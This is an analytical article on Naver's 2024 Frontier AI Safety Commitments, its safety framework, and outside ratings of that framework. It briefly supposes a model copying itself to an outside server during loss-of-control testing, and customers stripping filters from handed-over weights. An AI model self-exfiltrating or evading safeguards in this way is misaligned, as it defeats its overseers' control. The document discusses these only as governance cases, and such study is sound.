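# Naver and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

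## Naver at the AI Seoul Summit

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's largest search portal and builds its own large language models, the HyperCLOVA X family, around Korean language and culture. On 21 May 2024, Naver and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. "Frontier AI" here means highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks from such models, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below certain thresholds.

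Naver was founded in 1999 and has its headquarters in Seongnam, outside Seoul. According to its *Integrated Report 2023* (2024), its revenue in 2023 was 9.67 trillion won, 17.6% more than the year before. Search and advertising brought in 37% of that, online shopping 26% and cloud computing under 5%, with the rest coming from payments and from content such as web comics. Naver used language models mostly as parts of other products. HyperCLOVA X powers the chatbot CLOVA X, which Naver opened in August 2023, and the generative search service Cue:, which followed a month later. In a post on its approach to AI safety, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model and "just the third hyper-scale generative AI model in the world".

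Naver also promotes sovereign AI, which Jie (2024), in *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'*, defined as a nation's ability to develop AI models with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Naver offers to help other countries develop this ability. A month after the summit, its top executives visited Nvidia's headquarters in California to discuss this.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

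The Seoul meeting was the second in a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safe development of AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Naver and Samsung Electronics as confirmed attendees. Naver sent Ha Jung-woo, the head of its AI Innovation Center. In Maeil Business Newspaper's *Naver to attend AI Safety Summit in UK this week*, Ha took the invitation as recognition of Naver's "global-level AI technology and ethical capabilities" and promised to speak up so that Korea could play a leading role in global discussion of AI safety.

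The Bletchley participants wanted follow-up meetings every six months, and South Korea hosted the next one, broadening the agenda somewhat. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) set innovation and inclusivity beside safety as aims of the summit and announced that Korea would found its own AI Safety Institute. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' session by video link on the evening of 21 May, where ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. Asia Economy's *President Yoon* lists eleven technology figures who took part, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, the Samsung chairman Lee Jae-yong and Naver's founder, Lee Haejin. On 22 May ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, while the Korean government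 ran a parallel AI Global Forum there.

*The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, and notes that attendance fell. It still counts the summit a success, chiefly because ten countries and the EU agreed there to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The wider agenda helped Naver, because its case about culture and national independence was easier to make at a summit on "inclusivity" than it would have been at one on catastrophic risk alone.

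### The sixteen signatories

The governments announced the Commitments on the first day of the summit. Nine of the sixteen companies were American. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that two more American and two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
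|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google / Google DeepMind, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| France | Mistral AI | none |

The two governments emphasized the range of countries represented. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Sunak praises the agreement of "so many leading AI companies from so many different parts of the globe". South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said that no single country or company could secure AI safety alone.

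Signatures from several countries had a purpose beyond publicity. A company that signs a voluntary pledge accepts a limit that its rivals are free to ignore. If only American laboratories had signed, a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi could have passed the same thresholds without breaking a pledge, giving the Americans an excuse to follow. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early outside reaction, welcomed the signatures of Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company as good for international governance. It also warned that people notice which companies have safety plans but pay almost no attention to what the plans contain or whether the companies follow them, a concern that applies to Naver as much as to any other company.

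Naver's and Samsung's signatures mattered for a different reason from the Chinese company's, since few people feared that Naver would overtake OpenAI if it stayed out. South Korea was co-hosting the summit and could hardly ask foreign companies for a promise that its own leading companies had declined to make. The two signatures also gave the Korean government a role afterwards, because the Commitments provide for companies to take advice from their home governments, where appropriate, when they set their thresholds. Britain, the other host, had no signatory of its own except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Naver was a more natural fit than Samsung for a pledge about AI models, because Samsung mainly makes chips and devices.

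Companies could attend the summit without signing the commitments, so Naver had a choice. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants includes LG AI Research, SK Telecom and China's Tencent, none of which signed.

Naver's public statements contain little about the Commitments. The British press release carries comments from thirteen of the sixteen signatories. Naver, Samsung and Mistral are missing, although each had its founder or chairman in the leaders' session that day. They may simply have missed a deadline. It is harder to explain why Naver's own English-language announcement of 22 May, which covers Lee Haejin's speech at length, never mentions the Commitments. The announcement promises a safety framework for the following month, but ties that promise to Naver's existing AI ethics principles. Naver's August post on AI safety cites its presence at Bletchley Park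 but omits the pledge it signed in Seoul.

Ha Jung-woo has come closest to explaining why Naver signed. In a 2024 interview, Asia Economy's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, Ha recalled that even before releasing its first HyperCLOVA model, the company had thought of it as "an extremely powerful double-edged sword". In January 2024 Naver set up a Future AI Center, led by Ha, who reported directly to the chief executive, because it judged that worldwide concern about AI safety required formal internal governance. Signing is consistent with that concern, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that Naver had welcomed its invitation to Bletchley as recognition and wanted to keep its place among the leading developers.

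Ha was close to the host government too. His slides for a talk that April, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* ("The great changes brought by hyperscale AI and our response"; Ha, 2024), list him as chair of the AI and data subcommittee of a presidential committee and a member of a committee of the science ministry, which co-hosted the ministers' meeting. This makes it unlikely that the Commitments surprised Naver. It doesn't prove that the government pressured Naver, and LG and SK Telecom evidently felt free to stay out.

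### Lee Haejin's argument

Lee Haejin, then Naver's global investment officer, argued in the leaders' session that AI safety requires many different AI models. He compared AI with search, Naver's original business. People who search by keyword choose from a page of results, whereas an AI system gives them an answer. Translations differ in how strongly he put this. In Naver's English text, AI "usually provides specific answers right away, reducing the range of options". In The Korea Times' *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024), AI "gives no choice but to accept its answer". Lee thought the effect would be greatest on children and teenagers.

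Lee then turned from individual users to culture as a whole. If a few AI models dominate, he said, people will learn history and culture from those models' answers, and the models will shape the future by shaping what people believe about the past. He quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about who controls the past. History looks different from different places, he argued, so the world needs many models that understand the culture and circumstances of their own regions. He said Naver would supply technology in some form to countries that wanted a sovereign AI.

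The first step is overstated in the stronger translation, since a chatbot will give three rival views of a war if a user asks for them, though Lee could fairly answer that a twelve-year-old usually won't ask. The step to regional models is weaker, because it secures variety between countries, while the worry was about the choice open to one person. A teenager in Busan who asks one Korean model about the Korean War still gets one answer, which may well come from the company that already runs the country's largest portal. Regional models would also protect Korea's past from Californian defaults but not from Korean ones. The Orwell line makes this problem worse for Lee, because in the novel it is the slogan of a ruling party that rewrites its own country's records, and an AI model under national control is a fairly good tool for that.

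It is unclear how Lee's remarks relate to the pledge Naver had just signed, which deals with severe risks such as the misuse of a powerful model by bad actors. Understanding Korean history does not make a model that could help someone build a weapon any less dangerous. If anything, when more developers build highly capable models, more of them have to keep those models within risk thresholds. The Samsung chairman's remarks to the same session, as reported in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*, were vaguer than Lee's but closer to the subject, because he mentioned minimising misuse.

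Lee's conclusion was also Naver's sales pitch. Naver (2024) announced the promised framework in June under the title *NAVER Unveils AI Safety Framework to Build Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem*. The business has since become large. In July 2026, Naver, Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield announced plans to expand what they call Korea's sovereign AI infrastructure at Naver's Sejong data centre from 55 to 200 megawatts (Naver, 2026).

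Naver's argument has decent support despite the company's commercial motive. The hosts had put inclusivity on the agenda, and Yoon dwelt on fake news, the digital divide and the health of democracy in his opening remarks. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, another signatory, also raised everyday harms, naming disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns in his statement for the British press release. Local knowledge also matters for safety testing. Ha pointed out that the explosive subjects in South Korea are age, region and feminism, whereas in the United States it would be race. A test suite written in English for American users will miss some of what is harmful in Korean, and a company with Korean data and Korean testers is better placed to find it. In his speech, Lee promised diversity in addition to a safety framework, not as a replacement for one.

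That reply is valid for offensive, biased or misleading output, but not for severe risks, where the answer depends entirely on the framework.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Naver signed a second document that week, which fits Lee's speech much better. On 22 May, at the AI Global Forum, fourteen companies adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Its three parts follow the summit's themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Under safety, the companies promise to have internal risk management policies, to work on methods such as watermarking that help users recognise AI-generated content, and to give attention, "where appropriate", to outside evaluations by bodies such as an AI safety institute. Under innovation, they promise continued investment, help for small firms and start-ups, and training for new specialists. Under inclusivity, they promise services for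 vulnerable groups and solutions that are "regionally and culturally appropriate", which is nearly the point Lee made in the speech.

The Business Pledge names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments among several initiatives that its signatories will work in line with. The pledge is much less demanding than the Commitments, and a company could meet most of it without changing its existing practices. It contains no thresholds, no duty to publish a safety framework and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

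Eight companies signed both documents: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. The other eight signatories of the Commitments, including Meta, Amazon and Zhipu.ai, did not sign the Business Pledge. Six companies signed only the Business Pledge. Four were Korean (LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao), and the other two were Adobe and Salesforce. Cisco joined these six in August. LG AI Research also signed an agreement with UNESCO at the summit venue for an open online course on AI ethics (LG, 2024).

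Six Korean companies promised to develop AI responsibly, and two of them, Naver and Samsung, also promised to publish the thresholds at which they would stop.

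## What the Commitments asked of Naver

The promise about thresholds is part of a document of roughly a thousand words, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces in full as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly. Eight numbered paragraphs explain what this involves under three "outcomes": managing risks (I to V), accountability inside the company (VI) and transparency to outsiders (VII and VIII). Each company also had to show how it had met these commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

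The only deadline in the Commitments was for publishing a safety framework. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the date as 10 February 2025. Naver had almost nine months to publish its framework and did so after four weeks.

The Commitments don't define "severe risks". The best clue to what the hosts meant is from the ministers' meeting a day later, where 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for such risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* uses help with building biological and chemical weapons as its example.

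### The eight paragraphs

Under paragraph I, a company must assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. The company should also consider, as appropriate, the results of evaluations by outside evaluators and its home government.

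Paragraph II concerns thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigated it. A company has to explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. It may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. A promise to avoid "unacceptable harm to society" would not meet this last condition. Anthropic comes closer with one of its thresholds, a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes this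 threshold in its December 2025 edition.

Paragraph III requires the company to describe how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour and securing its unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Under Paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a risk threshold may continue developing or deploying it only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below it, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest clause in the document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure to deploy.

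The word "develop" matters because thieves or careless staff can cause harm with a model that the company has never released. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. Of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. However, a dangerous capability doesn't trigger the clause as long as the safeguards work, and the company decides whether they do.

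The remaining paragraphs are less demanding. Under paragraph V, the company keeps investing in its methods and takes account of emerging standards and science. Paragraph VI covers internal governance, including clear roles and enough resources. Under paragraph VII, the company tells the public how it is implementing the preceding commitments, but it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted parties such as its home government, as appropriate. Paragraph VIII requires the company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess its risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders are not involved.

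Separately, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices:

- internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) for severe and novel threats
- work toward sharing information
- protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders
- incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images
- public reports on what models can and cannot do, and on their appropriate uses
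- priority for research on societal risks
- use of frontier AI against the world's greatest challenges

Naver was already doing some of this. In August 2024 it described regular red-teaming in 14 areas and work on invisible watermarks for AI-generated content. It named hate speech, violence, bias, factual errors and copyright. These are real problems for a search company, but they are not the severe threats on the list. Companies have tended to do the easier items first. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

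### A hypothetical Naver model

Suppose Naver trains a new HyperCLOVA X model, much larger than the last, for its own chatbot and for sale to foreign governments. The risk considered here is that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. NAVER (2024) lists the development of hazardous biochemical weapons among the misuses its framework addresses. All the results below are invented.

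Naver begins the assessment under paragraph I with a cheap test during training. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leaders, suggests a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. Naver decides that a score of 50% will trigger a more expensive test, and the new model scores 65%. In the second test, also from the template, people without expert training attempt harmless tasks that require skills similar to those used in weapons work. Naver recruits 100 science graduates and gives half of them the model without its safeguards. Fifteen of the 50 with the model finish the tasks, compared with four of the 50 without it.

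Under paragraph II, Naver has already published a threshold that treats the risk as intolerable if a model at least doubles the success rate of such people. It has explained why it chose a doubling, consulted the Korean government, and described a situation it would never accept, such as a lone graduate producing a dangerous pathogen under the model's guidance. The new model has nearly quadrupled the success rate, so it has crossed the threshold.

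Naver applies the mitigations it described under paragraph III. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the questions and answers, and tightens security around the weights. It then repeats the trial with people who try to get around the safeguards. This time six of 50 succeed, one and a half times the rate without the model.

Paragraph IV now allows Naver to release the model in its own chatbot, where it controls the filters. But a foreign government wants a copy of the weights to run in its own data centre, where its engineers could remove the filters and bring the success rate back to 15 in 50. Naver would have to refuse the sale or find a safeguard that still works once the government has the weights. This is awkward for a company that sells sovereign AI, because customers who want control over their AI have good reason to want the weights. If the safeguards had failed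 in the chatbot too, and nothing else had worked, Naver could not have released the model in any form. If it also could not protect the weights from theft, it would have had to stop developing the model.

### Where the text leaves room

Naver makes every important decision in this example. If it had set the threshold at a fivefold increase, a model with the same test results would have passed without any safeguards. The Commitments do not specify how high a threshold may be, and the phrase "as appropriate" makes four duties depend on the company's judgement: assessment before and during training, consideration of evaluations, the home government's input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details.

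Because the science is developing, the signatories' approaches to the three outcomes may also "evolve in the future", provided that the companies give their reasons in public updates. A clause like this was sensible in 2024, when few companies had written a framework and nobody knew which tests would prove useful. But it sets no notice period and doesn't prevent a company from raising a threshold after a model has crossed it. Naver could raise its threshold from a doubling to a fivefold increase the week after its trial, publish a paragraph of explanation and release the model. It would still have to meet the three outcomes, because the clause covers only the approach to them, but they are general enough to be a weak constraint.

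Nobody enforces the pledge, which provides for no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit: 4 Key Takeaways on AI Safety Standards and Regulations* includes two early criticisms. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, said he saw no mention of consequences. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

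Publishing a framework doesn't ensure that compliance can be checked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve frameworks and concluded that their vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. One remedy is to hire an outside reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had promised to commission them. The Seoul text would have been considerably stronger if it had required these reviews instead of saying "if at all".

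### The case for a voluntary pledge

In the UK government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Most other supporters stressed what the pledge could do by itself. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Beth Barnes of METR valued international agreement on "red lines". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto thought governments could not see enough to assess frontier risks, and praised the pledge for increasing transparency while leaving room for change.

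These views are closer to Bengio's than they look. Hadfield called the pledge a step towards "tangible and effective regulation", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. None of them argued that it would be enough. The best argument for starting with a pledge is that legislators can write better rules about thresholds once several companies have tried to set some. The danger is that a company can also cite its published framework when it argues to legislators that no law is necessary.

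Events since then support both sides. METR documents that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 now call for thresholds much like those in paragraph II. The Californian law also requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them, and the Seoul Commitments lack that compliance requirement. The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

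### Whether Naver's models count

All of these duties apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." On a strict reading, very few companies have such a model at any given time. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders would have nothing to assess and no thresholds to set. It might not even have to publish a framework, because the framework is supposed to show how the company handles its frontier models.

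The strict reading fits the wording of the definition, but it would make the signing meaningless for some of the companies, since the governments invited several that were well behind OpenAI and Google. The UK government also announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they had not already done so, and it made no exception for those that were behind. The more natural reading is that a company that signs and then publishes a framework accepts the duties for its own most capable models, even if other companies have more capable ones.

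A model's rank is also a poor guide to its danger, because its ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on whether a competitor's model can do more. The definition sets no date for "the most advanced models", so a model could trail the leaders of 2026 while easily surpassing those of May 2024. METR's template avoids the problem by using a fixed mark, such as the frontier of early 2024. A developer runs only cheap tests until it reaches the mark, then takes on the full set of measures. A smaller signatory could reasonably have met the Commitments this way without OpenAI's budget.

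Some signatories took a looser approach. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published three days before the Paris summit opened, describes the company's existing governance and says it aligns with the "core objectives" of the Seoul pledge, but sets no thresholds for severe risks. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices, with tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and also sets no such thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve documents as frontier safety policies, including Naver's, and lists IBM's and Samsung's separately.

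Naver would have struggled to rely on the strict reading in 2024 anyway, because its August post called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model. The label may have been marketing, but by Naver's own description, all eight paragraphs applied to the model. If Naver later decided that its models had fallen too far behind to need thresholds, it would be changing its approach and would owe the public an explanation.

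## Naver's 2024 safety framework and its outside assessments

Naver published its NAVER AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the Commitments, but most other signatories took far longer than Naver. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve companies' frameworks. Six of the original signatories among them published their first framework between 3 and 11 February 2025, around the Paris summit.

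Naver's framework was early but thin. Zhu counted 17 separate commitments in it, compared with 33 in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework and 73 in the first version of Anthropic's. The comparison is slightly unfair to Naver because Zhu worked from an English summary page, but the full text is only nine pages, including the cover and table of contents.

NAVER (2024) divides severe risks into two categories. Loss of control means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse means using AI systems to develop hazardous biochemical weapons, or using them in other ways "against their original purpose". Naver deserves credit for including loss of control, which Amazon and Meta left out of their frameworks. Naver built a scale for loss of control and a matrix for misuse.

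### The risk assessment scale

The scale sorts AI systems into three levels. "Hyperscale AI" is the lowest and has no evaluation cycle. "Frontier AI" covers systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver aims to evaluate these every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. For "future AI", Naver will choose a cycle once it knows what such systems can do. Because larger systems usually perform better, Naver allows performance to be estimated from training compute, the total calculation used to train a model.

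Suppose Naver evaluates a HyperCLOVA X model on 1 January, and that training it took 10²⁴ calculations. The next evaluation is due on 1 April. If Naver finishes a successor in mid-February that took 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sevenfold increase, it evaluates the new model at once. If the successor took 5 × 10²⁴, the evaluation could wait until April, and Naver could release the model six weeks before testing it for loss of control. Naver also says, less precisely, that language models need periodic reviews or an assessment after any "major" improvement in performance. This might close the gap, but Naver does not define "major".

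Compute is also only a rough measure of capability. A developer can make a finished model much more capable by giving it tools or training it further on worked solutions, with little extra compute. Stelling and colleagues scored Naver 0% on explaining how it accounts for such improvements in its assessments. The three-month cycle is therefore the more important part of the rule. The sixfold trigger matters mainly when a new generation of models is much larger than the last, since sixfold growth every quarter would multiply compute by almost 1,300 in a year.

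Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% for evaluation frequency, second among the twelve companies to Anthropic's 100%. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Zhu quotes, called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Naver's interval was shorter, but its threshold was higher.

Naver's framework has no rule for acting on the result of a loss-of-control evaluation. Naver names no test and describes the purpose of the scale as finding out whether loss-of-control risks "are positively correlated with the advancement of AI systems", which is a research question about a trend. Suppose the January model copied itself to an outside server in 5 of 100 trials and its successor does so in 30. Naver would have found its correlation, but its staff could not use the framework to decide whether 30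 is too many, or whether to stop training or cancel the release. The matrix has rules about deployment, but they cover only misuse. The sixfold rule determines only when Naver tests a model, and no part of the framework identifies a result that would be intolerable.

HyperCLOVA X's level is also uncertain. In the closing pages of the framework, Naver calls itself the third in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model" centred on Korean. Read literally, this would put its main model on the level that needs no evaluation. But two months later Naver described HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model, which suggests that it does need evaluation. The scale would also have had little purpose if it did not apply to Naver's own best model.

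On a three-month cycle, eight evaluations would have been due before Naver replaced the framework in July 2026. The framework contains no results and does not commit Naver to publishing any, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Naver kept to the schedule. Paragraph VII of the Commitments allows a company to withhold dangerous details, but a short notice giving the date and general outcome of each evaluation would have been little help to anyone trying to build a weapon.

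### The risk assessment matrix

For misuse, Naver classifies a system by whether its purpose is general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. In the web version posted in August 2024 (NAVER, 2024), these classifications lead to four outcomes.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
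| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

If Naver built a drug company a model that proposes new molecules and predicts their toxicity, the model would clearly have a special purpose. If Naver's staff judged the need for guardrails to be low, they would open the model to authorised users such as the company's chemists. Naver's press release gives a similar example, in which only people with specific qualifications can use a system for developing biochemical materials.

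But a model that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it could also help someone search for the most poisonous molecule. A more cautious team would judge the need for guardrails to be high, and under the matrix the model would then be withheld from everyone, including the chemists. Staff are told to work with different teams to calculate the probability of risks, but the framework sets no probability threshold between "low" and "high", so two careful teams could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

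The press release makes the "high" column more confusing. It says Naver withholds any system that needs extensive safety measures until the company has adequately reduced the risks, "regardless of their intended use". In the matrix, only general-purpose systems can be released after such a delay, so the drug company's model could never be released. The framework is also unclear on this point. It introduces the ban on special-purpose systems with the words "in theory" and elsewhere describes a delay until Naver has mitigated the risks.

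The press release is probably closer to what Naver meant, because a permanent ban makes little sense if engineers later find a safeguard that works. It is also closer to paragraph IV, which allows release once safeguards work. Read strictly, the matrix goes further than the pledge Naver signed, but that has limited value if staff can avoid the rule by choosing "low".

A general-purpose chatbot raises a different problem, because it may be able to provide a good deal of chemistry information even though nobody built it for that. Here Naver promises to restrict "special-use capabilities", which in practice would mean training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The framework gives "AI safety updates on HyperCLOVA X models" as an example of a technical measure but doesn't describe the updates. The only safety resources it names are three Korean datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi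 and KoBBQ. These cover sensitive questions and social bias, so they are useful for a Korean chatbot but of almost no use against biochemical weapons.

### The chain up to the board

Three bodies handle risks under the framework. Ha Jung-woo's Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss potential risks. A risk management working group decides which of these to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

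Naver's framework gives directors the final decision on whether to release a dangerous system, which was rare. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% for board oversight, a score that only OpenAI matched, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Naver's score looks generous, because the only evidence for it is one line in a list, whereas OpenAI's framework gives a board committee the power to demand reports and allows the board to reverse management's decisions.

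The working group is the weak point because no rule obliges it to pass particular kinds of risk on to the directors. If an engineer at the Future AI Center worried that the drug company's model could design poisons, and the group considered the worry exaggerated, the directors might never hear of it, because the engineer has no other way to report it to them. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and 0% for internal audit, incident procedures and protecting staff who speak up.

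### How the framework compares with the Commitments

Naver's framework covers most of the subjects in the Commitments but is weakest on those that would limit what the company can do.

| Paragraph | Naver's 2024 framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Three-monthly goal for loss of control and lifecycle assessment for misuse; no use of outside or government evaluations | Partial |
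| II. Thresholds | Two named risks and a choice between "low" and "high"; no intolerable result | Poor |
| III. Mitigations | Restricted access and general guardrails; no measures to secure model weights | Partial |
| IV. Halting | Conditions for withholding deployment over misuse; none for stopping development | Partial |
| V. Continued investment | Plans for new benchmarks, joint research and regular updates | Good |
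| VI. Internal governance | Three bodies with distinct roles; no detail on resources | Fair |
| VII. Public transparency | A public framework; no promise to publish results | Partial |
| VIII. Outside involvement | University partners and a public red-teaming event; no outside review of the framework or of Naver's adherence to it | Partial |

The missing thresholds are the most serious failure, because paragraph IV depends on them. Naver cannot promise to stop when a risk becomes intolerable if it has not decided what intolerable means. Few companies had written such thresholds by June 2024, but that is a weak excuse, because three of Naver's fellow signatories had published frameworks by then and a much smaller company set a numerical threshold two weeks later. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models and had not yet signed the Commitments, published a policy on 2 July 2024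 with a trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Magic's number was only a starting point, but outsiders could check a model against it.

The framework discusses at some length Naver's plan to develop sovereign AI jointly with governments and companies abroad, including the risks particular to each culture and the benchmarks needed to measure them. It does not address model weights or how to prevent their theft, which leaves a gap in the plan because such partners may want the weights.

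The framework involves outsiders mainly as research partners and testers. Naver works with Seoul National University and KAIST, a leading technical university. In April 2024 it held a public red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas, including disinformation, bias and cyberattacks. This was real outside testing, but the seven areas did not include biochemical weapons or loss of control. Naver also planned to work with national AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to build its framework into CHEC, its existing advisory process on AI ethics.

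### SaferAI's assessment

The most detailed outside assessment comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' management of AI risks. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. On this scale, 10% means the company barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Naver came eleventh, just behind Magic on 11% and ahead of Cohere on 8%.

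| | Naver | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Overall** | **10%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

Naver lost marks on risk identification for omitting, without explanation, nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, and AI that automates AI research. It also published no risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. The reviewers gave Naver slight credit for its interest in special use cases, which they took as a sign that it had at least thought about how people might misuse a system.

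Naver scored poorly on risk analysis for the same reason it did on paragraph II. The reviewers found no indicators for loss of control and only a vague one for misuse. Naver promises to deploy systems once it has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, but does not say how much mitigation is sufficient. It scored 10% on halting development because it offers to delay deployment but sets no condition for stopping a model's development.

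On risk treatment, Naver and xAI were the only companies to score 0% for measures to keep a model secure. Naver also scored 0% for sharing evaluation results and for every criterion on outside checks of its tests and safeguards. Its 90% for its testing schedule added just over one point to its overall score, because that criterion accounts for only 1.25% of the total. Its 90% for board oversight added another 2.25 points. Together, these two criteria contributed about a third of Naver's overall score.

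Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, and some of their criteria go well beyond the Commitments, so Naver's score of 10% does not mean that it kept a tenth of its promises. One criterion is that companies express the risk they will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, which none of the twelve did. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. Small differences in rank also mean little, because the reviewers had to exercise judgement and a few changed marks could move Naver past Magic.

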